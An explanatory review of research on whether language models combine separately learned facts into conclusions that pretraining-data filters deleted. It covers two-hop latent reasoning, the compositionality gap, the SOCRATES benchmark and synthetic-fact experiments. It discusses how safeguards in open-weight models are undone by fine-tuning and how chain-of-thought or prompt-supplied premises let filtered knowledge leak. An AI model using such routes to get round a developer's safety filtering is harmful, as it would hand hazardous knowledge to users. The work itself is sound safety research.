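# Whether language models can combine harmless training facts into conclusions that filters removed

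## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. In doing so, it learns many of the facts in the text, including some that its developer would rather keep out, such as those that would help someone build a weapon. Before training, the developer can filter out the passages that state such facts. Each remaining sentence may be harmless, yet several together may imply what the developer removed. How well filtering works depends on whether a model can combine those sentences.

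### How a model acquires a fact

A network's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. In pretraining, the developer starts with random parameters and adjusts them gradually over hundreds of billions of tokens or more. Most of a model's information about the world comes from this stage. Fine-tuning trains the pretrained model further on a much smaller set of texts, for instance to make it answer questions.

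Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, distinguish knowing a fact from memorising a sentence. They count a model as knowing that Paris is the capital of France only if it holds the fact independently of the sentence it read. To measure this, they trained small models on biographies of invented people and tested them on new sentences about the same people. The models first learned which birthplaces and employers were common across the whole population, then stopped improving for a while before they began to link particular birthplaces to particular names. The period without improvement grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data.

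Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, studied this process in a larger model. They resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of OLMo, an open language model, and inserted passages about invented things, such as the fortieth government of Mars. Each encounter with a passage raised the probability that the model gave to the right words, and the gain then faded until the next encounter. These gains accumulate if a fact comes up often enough, but if it comes up too rarely, the model may never learn it. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), accuracy on invented facts rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from 10 to 100 exposures helps about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

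Chang and colleagues also tested whether models learned more than the exact wording of a passage. The probability of the exact training sentence rose most, the probability of a paraphrase rose less, and the probability of a statement combining several sentences from the passage rose least, although this last gain usually faded more slowly. The sentences to combine were all in one passage, which is an easier case than combining facts from separate documents.

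New facts are harder to add by fine-tuning. *The Future of Facts* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models learned new facts slowly during fine-tuning and became more prone to hallucination, the confident statement of falsehoods. Zucchet and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model on facts about new people quickly damaged its knowledge of people it had already learned about. Many experiments on combining facts use fine-tuning to teach a model synthetic facts, which are invented so that the model cannot already know them. Filtering mainly affects pretraining, so a model that fails to combine facts learned in fine-tuning might still combine facts learned in pretraining.

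### Why developers filter

A training-data filter selects which pieces of text in a collection a model will train on. Typically, a program scores each document for harmful content and removes those that score above a threshold. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used this method at the AI developer Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*.

The alternative is to train on everything and suppress the unwanted knowledge afterwards. Chen and colleagues note that methods for removing knowledge from a trained model often leave some of it behind or damage other abilities. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, add that adversaries can easily get around safeguards added after training. The problem is worst in open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies and users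 can retrain them. According to O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, at most several hundred steps of further fine-tuning consistently undo existing safeguards. They hypothesized that an attacker would find it much harder to bring out knowledge that the model had never learned.

Some developers already filter their training data, but there is little public information about it. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation for an open-weight model, which describes filtering for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that the large companies reveal little about their pretraining. The phrase "filtering for harmful content" also does not always mean the same thing. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), it covers personal data and sexual material, while detection tailored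 to individual harms is planned for future training.

### Two facts and the item between them

A single-hop fact states one relation between two things, such as "The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon" or "The spouse of John Lennon is Yoko Ono." Answering a two-hop question requires chaining two such facts. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) gives the example "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" Lennon is the bridge entity, which links the two facts but isn't named in the question.

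A model can reach the answer in two ways. It can write that the performer is John Lennon and that his wife is Yoko Ono. These written intermediate steps are called a chain of thought. Or it can combine the two facts inside the network and answer "Yoko Ono" immediately, which is called latent composition. A correct immediate answer does not prove latent composition, because many web pages mention Ono and *Imagine* together and the model may have just learned that association. Reaching the right answer without using the bridge entity is called a shortcut.

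### Fish oil and Raynaud's disease

The best-known case of an unstated conclusion in published text predates language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, compared two sets of medical articles. One reported that eicosapentaenoic acid, a component of fish oil, can make blood less viscous. The other reported abnormally viscous blood in patients with Raynaud's disease, in which the blood vessels of the fingers close up in the cold. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* adds another link, which is that Raynaud patients' platelets tend to clump together and fish oil reduces the clumping. Swanson concluded that fish oil might help these patients. He wrote in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989) that nobody had proposed this before.

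Swanson's evidence that the two literatures had no contact was the pattern of citations. In *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) call two literatures noninteractive if they don't cite each other and are seldom or never cited together. They grant that somebody may have made the connection privately, and claim only that no one had published it. That claim is the one that matters for a training corpus, because the corpus is also a record of published text.

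This question has the same structure as the Lennon question, with blood viscosity linking fish oil to the disease. But the premises about blood only make a benefit plausible, whereas those about Lennon settle the answer. Swanson and Smalheiser likewise say that joining two literatures does not prove a link but points to one worth investigating. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), a trial with 32 patients, partly supported the idea. In the fish-oil group, the median time before an attack began rose from 31.3 to 46.5 minutes after six weeks. Patients with primary Raynaud's, who have the condition on its own, benefited, but those with secondary Raynaud's, who have it alongside another disease, did not.

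Suppose a developer had a corpus of medical articles from 1985 and wanted to keep a model from learning about the possible benefit. A search for passages that state the benefit would find none, so the developer would delete nothing, and the corpus would still imply the conclusion.

### When removing the statements suffices

*Connecting the Dots* (2024) raised the general question, whether a model could reconstruct censored knowledge from what the censor leaves behind. It helps to state it exactly. Let *D* be a training corpus and *F* a fact. Take out of *D* every passage that states *F*, in whatever wording, and train a model on the rest. The filter suffices for *F* only if that model cannot produce *F* in any of these situations:

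- (a) A user asks, and the model answers at once.
- (b) A user asks, and the model writes out steps before it answers.
- (c) A user supplies a missing fact in the prompt, and the model combines it with what it learned in training.

A model that guesses will sometimes be right, so "cannot" needs a standard. The sensible standard is chance, meaning the model produces *F* no more often than it would if it had learned none of the facts that imply *F*. The definition also assumes that the filter removed every statement of *F*. If the filter missed a paraphrase, the model may have learned *F* directly, and its success is not evidence that it combined facts.

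A model may fail in situation (a) and succeed in (b) with the same knowledge. Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned four models on synthetic facts about who was married to whom and where each spouse was born. The models recalled the single facts and answered two-hop questions well when they wrote out the steps. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance. They did better when one of the two facts came from pretraining, so the failure is not general. Part of the reason may be that the network passes its input through a fixed sequence of layers. To answer immediately, it has to find the bridge entity in the earlier layers and use it to look up the second fact in the remaining ones. If the model writes down the bridge entity's name first, the name becomes part of the input, and the second lookup can start from the first layer.

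In situation (c), the model lacks a fact it needs, and written steps can only join facts that it has. If a filter had removed every article about Raynaud's disease, a model could reason about fish oil without connecting it to patients with the disease. If a user then mentions that their blood is abnormally viscous, this supplies the missing link, and the model may be able to complete the inference. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. This was an open-book test, in which the prompt contains relevant text. In a closed-book test, the model has only what it learned in training. The test was also an easier version of (c), since the prompt supplied the kind of knowledge that the filter had removed and not just one link of a chain.

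The three situations also require different knowledge from the user. In (a) and (b), the user only needs to know what to ask. In (c), the user must already know part of the answer and recognise that it matters, which many people with bad intentions will not manage but a specialist might.

### Chains and scattered hints

The fish oil and Lennon examples are both cases of chaining, in which each fact is a necessary step on its route to the conclusion. A corpus can also imply a fact through the number of hints it contains. *The Creation of New Knowledge by Information Retrieval and Classification* (Davies, 1989) lists the two separately among the forms that undiscovered public knowledge can take, as "an undrawn conclusion from two or more premises" and "the cumulative evidence of weak, independent tests".

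Drawing a conclusion from the second sort of evidence is induction. For example, suppose a coin is either fair or lands heads 70% of the time. One head favours the biased coin by a factor of only 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, and one tail favours the fair coin, since 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. Each toss is weak evidence, but after 70 heads and 30 tails the factors multiply to 1.4⁷⁰ × 0.6³⁰, or about 3,700 to 1 for the biased coin.

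Out-of-context reasoning means drawing a conclusion from information that was in a model's training data but is not in its prompt. In inductive out-of-context reasoning, the model infers one hidden fact from many training examples that each give weak evidence for it. For example, it might infer a coin's bias from tosses that are each recorded in a separate document.

The difference matters for filtering because deleting one toss out of a hundred changes almost nothing, while deleting one link breaks a chain if there is no other route. There often is another route. In another case, Swanson found eleven indirect connections between magnesium deficiency and migraine, so a filter that removed one would have left ten.

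### Three kinds of filter

An explicit-statement filter removes only text that states the unwanted fact. A topic filter removes text about a whole subject, whether or not it states an unwanted fact. An implication-aware filter also removes harmless text that implies the unwanted fact when combined with other text.

An explicit-statement filter would remove nothing from the 1985 corpus. A topic filter aimed at Raynaud's disease would remove the reports on viscosity, along with everything else a doctor might want to know about the condition. Useful knowledge lost this way is the filter's collateral damage. Researchers call the knowledge a filter should remove the forget domain, and the knowledge it should leave intact the retain domain. The boundary between them may not be clean. Anthropic lists as an open problem the possibility that some abilities with both good and harmful uses are too entangled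 with general knowledge for any method to separate.

An implication-aware filter could in principle remove only the few reports that connect fish oil with the disease. It would first have to find the connection, and a program that scores one document at a time cannot do that, because the connection follows only from the documents taken together. A corpus of *n* documents contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. O'Brien and colleagues report that pretraining collections contain at least hundreds of millions of documents, and a hundred million documents already make about 5 × 10¹⁵ pairs. Conclusions that need three documents would add more combinations. Swanson and Smalheiser narrowed their own search with software that listed the words two sets of article titles had in common, but a person who knew the subject still had to decide which of those words marked a real connection.

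## How two-hop composition is measured without shortcuts

An implication-aware filter is worth using only if models combine the facts that simpler filters leave in the data. Researchers usually test this by asking a model two-hop questions and making it answer immediately. A wrong answer might only mean that the model never learned one of the two facts, so they also ask about each fact separately.

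### The compositionality gap

Let *K* be the number of two-hop questions for which the model answers both single-hop questions correctly. Let *C* be the number of those *K* questions on which it also gets the two-hop answer right. The compositionality gap is

gap = (*K* − *C*) / *K* = 1 − *C*/*K*

In an invented set of 200 questions of the form "Where was A's spouse born?", suppose a model names the spouse correctly in 180 cases, the spouse's birthplace in 170, and both in 160, so *K* = 160. If it answers 72 of those 160 two-hop questions correctly, the gap is 88/160, or 55%. Suppose it also answers 10 of the other 40 correctly. The formula excludes these 10 answers, but they are a concern because the model apparently lacked a fact it needed for each one.

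Ofir Press and colleagues made the original measurement in 2022 by asking OpenAI's GPT-3 models questions about celebrities and encyclopaedic facts. The models consistently failed to combine facts they could recall individually. According to *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), the work suggested that making a model larger would not by itself solve the problem. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Khandelwal and Pavlick found that later models still had a gap. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a gap of 49% across four tasks. Two tasks were about facts (the capital of a park's country and the birth year of a book's author), and two were about words and arithmetic.

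*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) describes a test of three small models on 20 hand-written chains. The models answered nearly every single-hop question correctly but only about half the chains. Their wrong answers were typically the bridge entity, such as "Denmark" for a question about the capital of Hamlet's country. In these cases the model apparently completed the first hop but not the second. Wording also affected scores, with one model getting 12 chains right with one phrasing and 14 with another.

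### Right answers without composition

The gap counts every right answer as a success at composition, including those that a model reached by a shortcut.

The model may have memorised the answer to the two-hop question. For example, "In which country was the discoverer of penicillin born?" is meant to require identifying Alexander Fleming, the bridge entity, and then recalling where he was born. But a model that has memorised the phrase "the Scottish discoverer of penicillin" from a training text can answer without identifying Fleming.

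The first and last items may also have appeared together in training, as *Imagine* and Yoko Ono do on many web pages. One of the 20 chains runs from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. Most text about the tower mentions Paris, so a model could name the capital of the tower's country without first identifying France. The Leaning Tower of Pisa would be a better starting point, because a model that relied on the same kind of association would answer "Pisa" instead of "Rome".

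A model may also answer a two-hop question correctly by guessing a frequent answer. Suppose a prompt asks which country held the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. She was born in 1984, when the Games were in Los Angeles. A model that knows neither fact could still say "the United States", because that country has hosted the Games more often than any other. It could also reach that answer by a second shortcut, because Johansson is American and her name often appears near the country's name.

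Sometimes a question's wording contains the answer. Khandelwal and Pavlick's tasks include the chain from the Toyota Alphard, a car, to its maker, Toyota, and then to the company's headquarters, in a city also called Toyota. A model can answer correctly by copying the first word of the question. A question written as two hops can also require only one. Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, gives the example of the birthday of the 17th US president. Texts so often introduce Andrew Johnson as "the 17th US president" that a model may treat the phrase as another name for him.

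### Building the SOCRATES dataset

One response is to look for the bridge entity inside the network. Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tried this on 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They first checked whether mentioning "Superstition" rather than another song strengthened the network's internal signal for Stevie Wonder, who sang it, and found that it did in about 70% of cases. They then strengthened that signal artificially and checked whether the model's output moved closer to what it gives for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is", which happened in about 60% of cases. Both effects occurred together in about 40% of cases, where chance would give 25%. Results varied widely by prompt type, and for up to 23% of the types both effects occurred more than 80% of the time.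 These measurements show that a route through the bridge entity exists, but the model's answer could still have depended mainly on a shortcut.

The same researchers, Yang, Kassner and colleagues, went back to counting correct answers in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2025). Their dataset, SOCRATES, consists of questions chosen to leave no shortcut.

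The researchers first chose which relations and facts to use. A person's birth year followed by that year's Olympic host is a useful pair of relations because biographies rarely mention the host, so it gives many questions whose first and last items have no reason to appear together. A person's birthplace followed by its country would be a poor choice because biographies usually give both. They also left out facts that change often, so that they could compare models trained at different times, and stopped at two hops because scores were already so low that a third hop might have reduced them to zero.

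Next they excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. They could not search the training data of every model they tested, so they searched about 4.8 billion documents from other collections instead, and used Google Search as a further check. A single document that mentions both Johansson and the United States disqualifies that question, even if the document has nothing to do with the Olympics.

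They also removed cases in which a model might be guessing or exploiting a partial match between the wording of the question and the answer. For instance, a model that would still answer "the United States" with Johansson's name deleted from the prompt does not need to know when she was born, so its right answer to the full question is not evidence of composition.

Latent composability is the share of the remaining questions that the model answers correctly and directly, counting only questions whose two facts it can recall. It equals one minus the compositionality gap on the cleaned set.

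Shortcuts can change a score a lot. In the invented example, suppose that the two end items appear together in some document for 60 of the 160 questions, and that the model answered 54 of those 60 correctly. Removing those 60 questions leaves 18 right answers out of 100, and the gap rises from 55% to 82%. If 10 of the 18 turn out to be guesses, and the experimenter drops those questions too, the model has composed 8 of 90. Latent composability is then about 9%, compared with the 45% that the original score suggested. Real question sets may be just as vulnerable. Balesni and colleagues, citing the SOCRATES work, write that memorised answers can explain much, though not all, of models' success on two-hop questions without written steps. Shortcuts mostly add right answers, so Press's original measurement may have understated the gap.

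### Countries and years

The two best models reached a latent composability of 82.6% and 84.5% when the bridge entity was a country, but only 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. Over all questions they scored 8.4% and 7.6%. These overall scores are a poor guide to performance on country questions, which can have made up no more than about a tenth of the total. With a larger share, successes on them alone would have pushed the overall scores higher.

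When GPT-4o wrote out a chain of thought, it answered 92.8% of the questions correctly. So the questions were clear, and the model could combine the facts once it had written down the bridge entity. Yang and colleagues also consider it very unlikely that developers trained the models on text generated from a database of linked facts, because the models did so badly without written steps. Such text would have exposed the models to the two-hop answers, and no search of web documents could have detected that exposure.

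It is not settled why composition works so much better for countries than for years, and the paper presents its explanations as speculation. The one measured difference it reports is that the network more often forms an internal representation of the bridge entity on the kinds of question where composability is high. This fits the idea that the first hop fails more often for years, but it is not conclusive, because Khandelwal and Pavlick found only a weak correlation across tasks between such a representation and accuracy. The model they studied most closely correctly answered questions about the birth year of a film's director with no detectable internal trace of the director.

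How familiar the facts are may also matter, but the evidence is mixed. Greenblatt tested this with questions such as "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in (1900 + (atomic number of Rubidium))?" Rubidium's atomic number is 37, and probably no text connects the element with the 1937 winner. The questions also have so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%. When Greenblatt kept only the better-known facts, the score of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52%, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%.

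These scores also suggest that a number can serve as a bridge. They are not directly comparable with the SOCRATES scores, because they include questions whose facts the model may not know, and because both models saw filler text (the numbers from 1 to 300) after each question. Greenblatt adds that his questions are not very varied, and that Gemini 3 Pro, whose reasoning users cannot turn off, may occasionally have used hidden reasoning. Even so, a model that gets more than half of such questions right is combining some facts through numbers, and the 5% score for years seems to reflect the particular models and facts tested more than a fixed limit.

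### When the training data is secret

A search for co-occurrence gives a definite answer only if one has the training data, which most leading developers do not publish. Stand-in collections may lack a licensed book or a transcript that the model trained on, so a question with a shortcut stays in the test. They may also contain pages that the model never saw, so a good question is removed. Even with the right documents, a search for names can miss a page that refers to Johansson by a role she played or writes her name in another script. Balesni and colleagues judge filtering documents at this scale too difficult to support firm conclusions about how much of a model's success is memorisation.

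This is why Balesni and colleagues taught their models synthetic facts. No earlier document can link the two ends of an invented chain, and the experimenter decides whether its two facts ever share a document in training. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, went further and trained small networks from scratch on only invented symbols, so the researchers knew everything in the training data. Both groups gave up realism for this control. Balesni and colleagues warn that artificial setups can produce spurious failures, just as natural facts can produce spurious successes.

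### What a score implies for a filter

The SOCRATES scores were produced without removing anything from a training corpus. But its checks kept only questions for which no document in the search contained both the first item and the answer, so none of those documents could have stated the conclusion. This resembles what would remain after a filter deleted explicit statements of the conclusion. If a model composes two facts linked by a country 80% of the time, deleting every statement of that kind of conclusion would probably not prevent the model from producing it, as long as both premises remained.

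A high score on questions with shortcuts is harder to interpret. If the model had memorised the phrase about penicillin's Scottish discoverer, a filter for explicit statements would have deleted that phrase, and the model might then have failed. But the filter would keep a page where terms only co-occur, such as one that mentions the Eiffel Tower and Paris together without stating which country's capital Paris is. A right answer from that page is a false positive for someone studying reasoning, but it is still a leak for a developer, whether or not the model combined any facts.

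Low scores are less reassuring than they seem. A score of 5% covers only immediate answers, and GPT-4o's result with a chain of thought shows that it may be a poor guide to what a model can do when a user lets it write out its reasoning. The score is also an average, and the model may combine some facts every time. The overall 8% would have badly misled a developer whose unwanted facts were linked through countries, so the relevant score is the one for the kind of fact the filter is meant to remove.

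## When the two facts are learned in separate documents

A developer who deletes every statement of a conclusion may leave its premises in separate documents. Balesni and colleagues studied this situation with synthetic facts and posted the first version of their paper in November 2024. Its title was *The Two-Hop Curse*, and its subtitle claimed that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. They later changed the title, and in the revised abstract they call models "undeniably capable" of latent composition. The two claims rest on different experiments, whose results depended on where the model had learned each fact.

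### Invented couples and their birthplaces

The researchers made up 693 triplets of a person, that person's spouse and the spouse's birth city. In one triplet, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The names are odd because the researchers chose ones that are single tokens for the model Llama 3. They put each of a triplet's two facts in its own documents, written as questions and answers in 30 wordings, so that the models would learn the fact and not just one sentence.

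For 450 of the triplets, the training data also contained the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), once with an immediate answer and once with written steps. The researchers included these examples to teach the models to combine facts. For the other 243 triplets, the training data contained only the two single-hop facts, and the researchers kept the two-hop questions for the test. Each fact and each version of the question had 30 wordings, for a total of 450 × 4 × 30 + 243 × 2 × 30 = 68,580 training items.

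The 243 held-out triplets match the case where a filter has removed every explicit statement of a conclusion. The training data contains both premises but not the conclusion, and it includes many similar conclusions about other people.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. All four recalled the individual facts, but they did well on the held-out questions only when they wrote out the steps, and were at chance otherwise. Accuracy alone might hide partial learning, since a model could raise the probability of the right city without making it the top choice. So for Llama and Qwen the researchers also measured the loss, which is higher when a model assigns an answer a lower probability. Throughout training, the loss on the correct cities was nearly the same as the loss on cities shuffled at random among the questions, so the person named in a question did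 not make the correct city detectably more likely.

Success with chain of thought also depended on the training examples. When the researchers left out the examples with written steps, Llama still recalled the single facts but became much worse at answering two-hop questions step by step. Its accuracy when answering immediately stayed at chance with every mixture of training data. GPT-4o did worse with written steps than the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest this may be a side effect of OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

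A filter that removed explicit statements of these 243 conclusions would therefore have kept them from users who demanded an immediate answer, but users who let the model write out its reasoning would usually still have got them.

### Layer order and a trained bridge

Balesni and colleagues tested two explanations for the failure on Llama 3 8B. The first was that the network stores the facts in the wrong order. If the marriage is stored in layer 20 and the birthplace in layer 10, the network identifies Hay only after passing the layer where it could look up Hay's birthplace.

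This explanation predicts a much higher score than the models got. If each fact sits in one layer, and the layers are random and independent, the marriage comes first about half the time, so a model with no other difficulty would answer about 50% of the questions. With two copies of each fact at random depths, the order fails only if both copies of the birthplace come before both copies of the marriage. That is one arrangement in six, so the model could answer about 83%. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* supports the role of copies with evidence that a network must learn each fact twice to answer two-hop questions immediately.

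The researchers also tried to force the model to store the facts in the right order across its layers. They trained only the first 12 or so layers on the marriages, then only the next 12 on the birthplaces, and then all layers on the two-hop examples, and went through these stages twice. The loss on held-out questions fell slightly but stayed close to chance. Training in stages also made the model somewhat worse at recalling single facts and at answering with written steps. This makes the test imperfect, but the 50% argument doesn't depend on it.

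The second explanation was that the network fails to find the bridge entity. To help the network find it, the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded layer 10 for representing Hay at the end of the phrase "Russ's spouse". One version rewarded an internal state from which the model would output the word "Hay". The other rewarded a state close to the vector that the network uses when "Hay" is an input. Neither version helped. The network learned to represent the bridge on the training questions but not on the held-out ones, so the experiment can't show whether representing the bridge properly would have been enough for the second hop. The researchers also point out that their objective rewarded the network for finding the bridge but not for using it.

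### Facts that share a document or a prompt

In the third experiment, the two facts of each triplet always appeared in the same training document, with the marriage first. Llama now answered held-out questions immediately with better-than-chance accuracy. The researchers fixed the order because of the reversal curse, in which models trained on "A is B" tend to fail when asked for A given B. A model learns to predict later words from earlier ones, so it can learn to predict Showing from Russ only if Showing comes after Russ.

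The two facts didn't have to be next to each other. Accuracy stayed about the same when the researchers inserted sentences between them about the couple's heights and love of climbing. Accuracy fell when the documents included other couples, with all the marriages listed first and the matching birthplaces after. It was still above chance with three other couples but fell to chance with ten, although the loss was still lower than for shuffled answers.

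Balesni and colleagues count this as latent composition, but they suggest that the model learns to predict Showing directly from Russ, which would be a shortcut. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about reasoning, though it is stronger evidence about filtering because the model produced a conclusion that did not appear in any sentence it was trained on.

Biographies often put both facts on one page, naming someone's wife in one sentence and her birthplace in the next. A filter that looks for a sentence stating the conclusion would keep such a page. These pages are also the easiest for a better filter to catch, because it can check each document for both premises without comparing pairs of documents. That filter would still miss the same premises in separate documents.

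The researchers also put the facts directly into the prompt, without any fine-tuning. The two relevant facts appeared in random order among facts about ten other couples, and Llama again did better than chance. With the facts in the prompt, the network doesn't have to retrieve them from its parameters. Even so, *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that models tend to fall back on random guessing when the prompt contains distracting premises. Filtering training data doesn't affect what users put in prompts, and a user who already has both premises hardly needs the model to combine them.

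### A new fact joined to a familiar one

The first experiment made both facts new to the model, but Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) made only one new in *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts*. They fine-tuned OLMo-7B on 20 sentences such as "John Doe lives in Tokyo" and then tested whether it would complete "The people in the city John Doe is from speak" with "Japanese". The new fact was the first hop in this dataset and the second hop in another, where the model learned who the mayor of Tokyo was and then had to name the mayor of the city that contains the Senso-ji temple.

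The model's score was the rank of the right answer among 20 options, with 0 as the top rank. Random ordering would give an average of 9.5. The average was 0.00 when the new fact came first and 1.80 when it came second. So the model could use a new fact in either position, though less well in the second. This test is more lenient than asking for an answer, because at an average rank of 1.80, nearly two wrong options on average were still more probable than the right one.

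Feng and colleagues then froze some of the network's 32 layers during fine-tuning, so that it had to store the new facts elsewhere. The model learned the facts perfectly either way, but the choice of layers determined what it could do with them:

| Layers frozen | Average rank, new fact first | Average rank, new fact second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24 | 6.50 | 0.50 |
| Last 8 | 0.10 | 6.60 |

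As assumed in the layer-order argument, a fact stored in early layers can serve as the first hop and a fact stored in late layers as the second. Ordinary fine-tuning stores facts at both depths. This redundancy makes 50% a lower bound in that argument, and it makes layer order an even less likely cause of the failure with Russ and Hay.

The results also depended on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. At about three times the best rate, OLMo learned the facts just as well but was much worse at inferring their implications. Three other models showed the same effects more weakly and were even more sensitive to such settings. So when a model recalls its facts but doesn't combine them, the cause may be how the experimenter trained it.

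Feng and colleagues also tested how a model acquires this ability. They paired each city with an animal, for instance Tokyo with the tiger, and made up two verbs, so that the fact "John Doe dax Tokyo" implied "John Doe wug the tiger". No sentence stated which animal belonged to which city. The model trained on both the facts and the implications for 80 people. It then learned only the facts for 20 new people, and the researchers tested whether it could work out their animals. It was much better at this if it had learned the first 80 people's facts before or alongside the implications than if all the implications had come first. The researchers' explanation is that a model that already knows a fact when it is trained on the implication can learn to derive the implication instead of memorising it.

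The 20 new people resemble conclusions that a filter has deleted, and the other 80 resemble everything the filter left in. An explicit-statement filter removes particular conclusions, but a web-scale corpus still contains many others from which a model can learn the same kind of inference. If the small experiment is a good guide to pretraining, such a filter does little to stop a model from learning to combine facts.

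### How often the model succeeds

Feng and colleagues used only people and cities. In their fourth experiment, Balesni and colleagues adapted that design to 17 datasets, each with about 20 synthetic facts that linked a fictional person to something real, such as a favourite programming language. They trained Llama 3 8B on these facts alone, without any two-hop examples. They then asked it questions, such as who created that person's favourite language, that also required a real-world fact.

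Llama recalled over 99% of the synthetic facts and about 65% of the natural ones. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. Because the people were fictional, this is good evidence that Llama combined the facts internally. In preliminary tests, the researchers found that differences in learning rate, number of passes through the data and paraphrasing did not explain the contrast with the first experiment.

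Some of the wrong answers must be due to missing knowledge. A rough success rate given knowledge of both facts is

0.20 / (0.99 × 0.65) ≈ 0.31

or a compositionality gap of about 69%. This probably overstates the model's ability, because it assumes that every right answer came from a question whose natural fact the model knew. Suppose it guessed correctly on 5% of the questions where it did not know that fact. Those guesses would account for 1.75 of the 20 percentage points, and the rate would fall to about 28%. Lucky guesses on the remaining questions would lower it further.

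The rate also averages over very different kinds of question. Suppose half the questions were of one kind, for which the model knew all the natural facts and answered 40% correctly, and half were of another kind, for which it knew 30% of the facts and answered none correctly. Overall, it would still know 65% of the facts and answer 20% of the questions correctly, but its success rate when it knew the facts would be 40% for the first kind and zero for the second. The real results varied a lot with the type of bridge entity and the type of answer.

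Shi (2026) reran this benchmark in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* and got somewhat lower scores. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 17% of the two-hop questions and 67% of the questions that named the real thing directly. Dividing the first score by the second gives a success rate of about 25%. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 11% and 66%, for a success rate of about 17%. Shi describes Llama's 17% score as a reproduction of the two-hop curse, whereas Balesni and colleagues treat their 20% as proof that the ability exists. These readings are compatible, because a model that scores reliably above chance can compose facts even if it usually fails to.

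This condition probably resembles many real filtering problems, in which an unwanted conclusion combines an obscure fact with a well-known one. If most of the correct answers a model gives without written reasoning came from memorised text, deleting text that states such conclusions would make those answers much less frequent. They would still be more frequent than chance, however, and a filter is sufficient only if it reduces them to chance. A user could also still ask the model to write out its reasoning.

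### The bridge as output and as input

Balesni and colleagues suggest that the failure occurs because the bridge entity, Hay, has a different role in each fact. Learning that Russ's spouse is Hay trains the model to output "Hay", whereas "Hay" is the input when the model learns that Hay was born in Showing. To answer the two-hop question without writing out the steps, the model must use its output representation of Hay in place of the input representation, and nothing in the separate facts trains the two to match. Writing out the steps avoids the problem because the model outputs the word "Hay" and then receives it as input. Putting both facts in one document also avoids it if the model learns to associate Russ directly with Showing.

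The hypothesis does not explain why composition works when one of the facts is natural, and the researchers leave that question open. Pretraining may have already trained the network to use the natural fact as a second hop. In networks trained from scratch, Zhang and colleagues found that composition worked only if the second fact had already been a second hop in training questions. Facts about a real programming language probably served as second hops many times during pretraining, while the fact about Hay's birthplace never did. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Feng's model had some success with mayors it had only just learned about.

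Other experiments support the idea that composition fails because of mismatched representations. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025), adding a trivial training task that maps each bridge item to itself made composition work in synthetic settings. The task presumably forces the network to represent the item the same way whether it is an input or an output.

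Shi tested the hypothesis more directly by changing facts that three models had already learned. After fine-tuning, a model might state that a certain person was now a citizen of Japan, yet still fail to name the head of state of that person's country. With ordinary fine-tuning, the models answered 30% of 213 such questions correctly. Shi then added a training objective that pulled the model's internal state at the phrase "the country of citizenship of" this person towards a chosen target. Accuracy was 22–23% when the target was the vector that makes a model output "Japan", and 25–27% when it was the input vector for "Japan". Accuracy rose to 62–71% when the target was the state that the original model reaches after reading "Japan" in a neutral sentence.

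These results support the first half of the hypothesis, that a representation suited to output is a poor starting point for the second hop. The second half needs revising, because the raw input vector was no better. The second hop seems to need a representation that the network builds over several layers as it processes the input. This may partly explain why neither version of the trained bridge helped Balesni and colleagues, since one aimed at the output and the other at the raw input. On their partly natural benchmark, Shi's method raised Llama's score from 17% to 49%, while their two versions reached at most 22%.

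The models already knew all of Shi's bridge entities well, so the method has not yet been shown to work for someone unfamiliar to them, like Hay. Still, the results mean that a wrong immediate answer is poor evidence that a model has lost the second fact or the ability to use it. A developer who saw only the 30% score might credit a filter with protection that came from how the model learned the first fact.

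### Spurious failures and spurious successes

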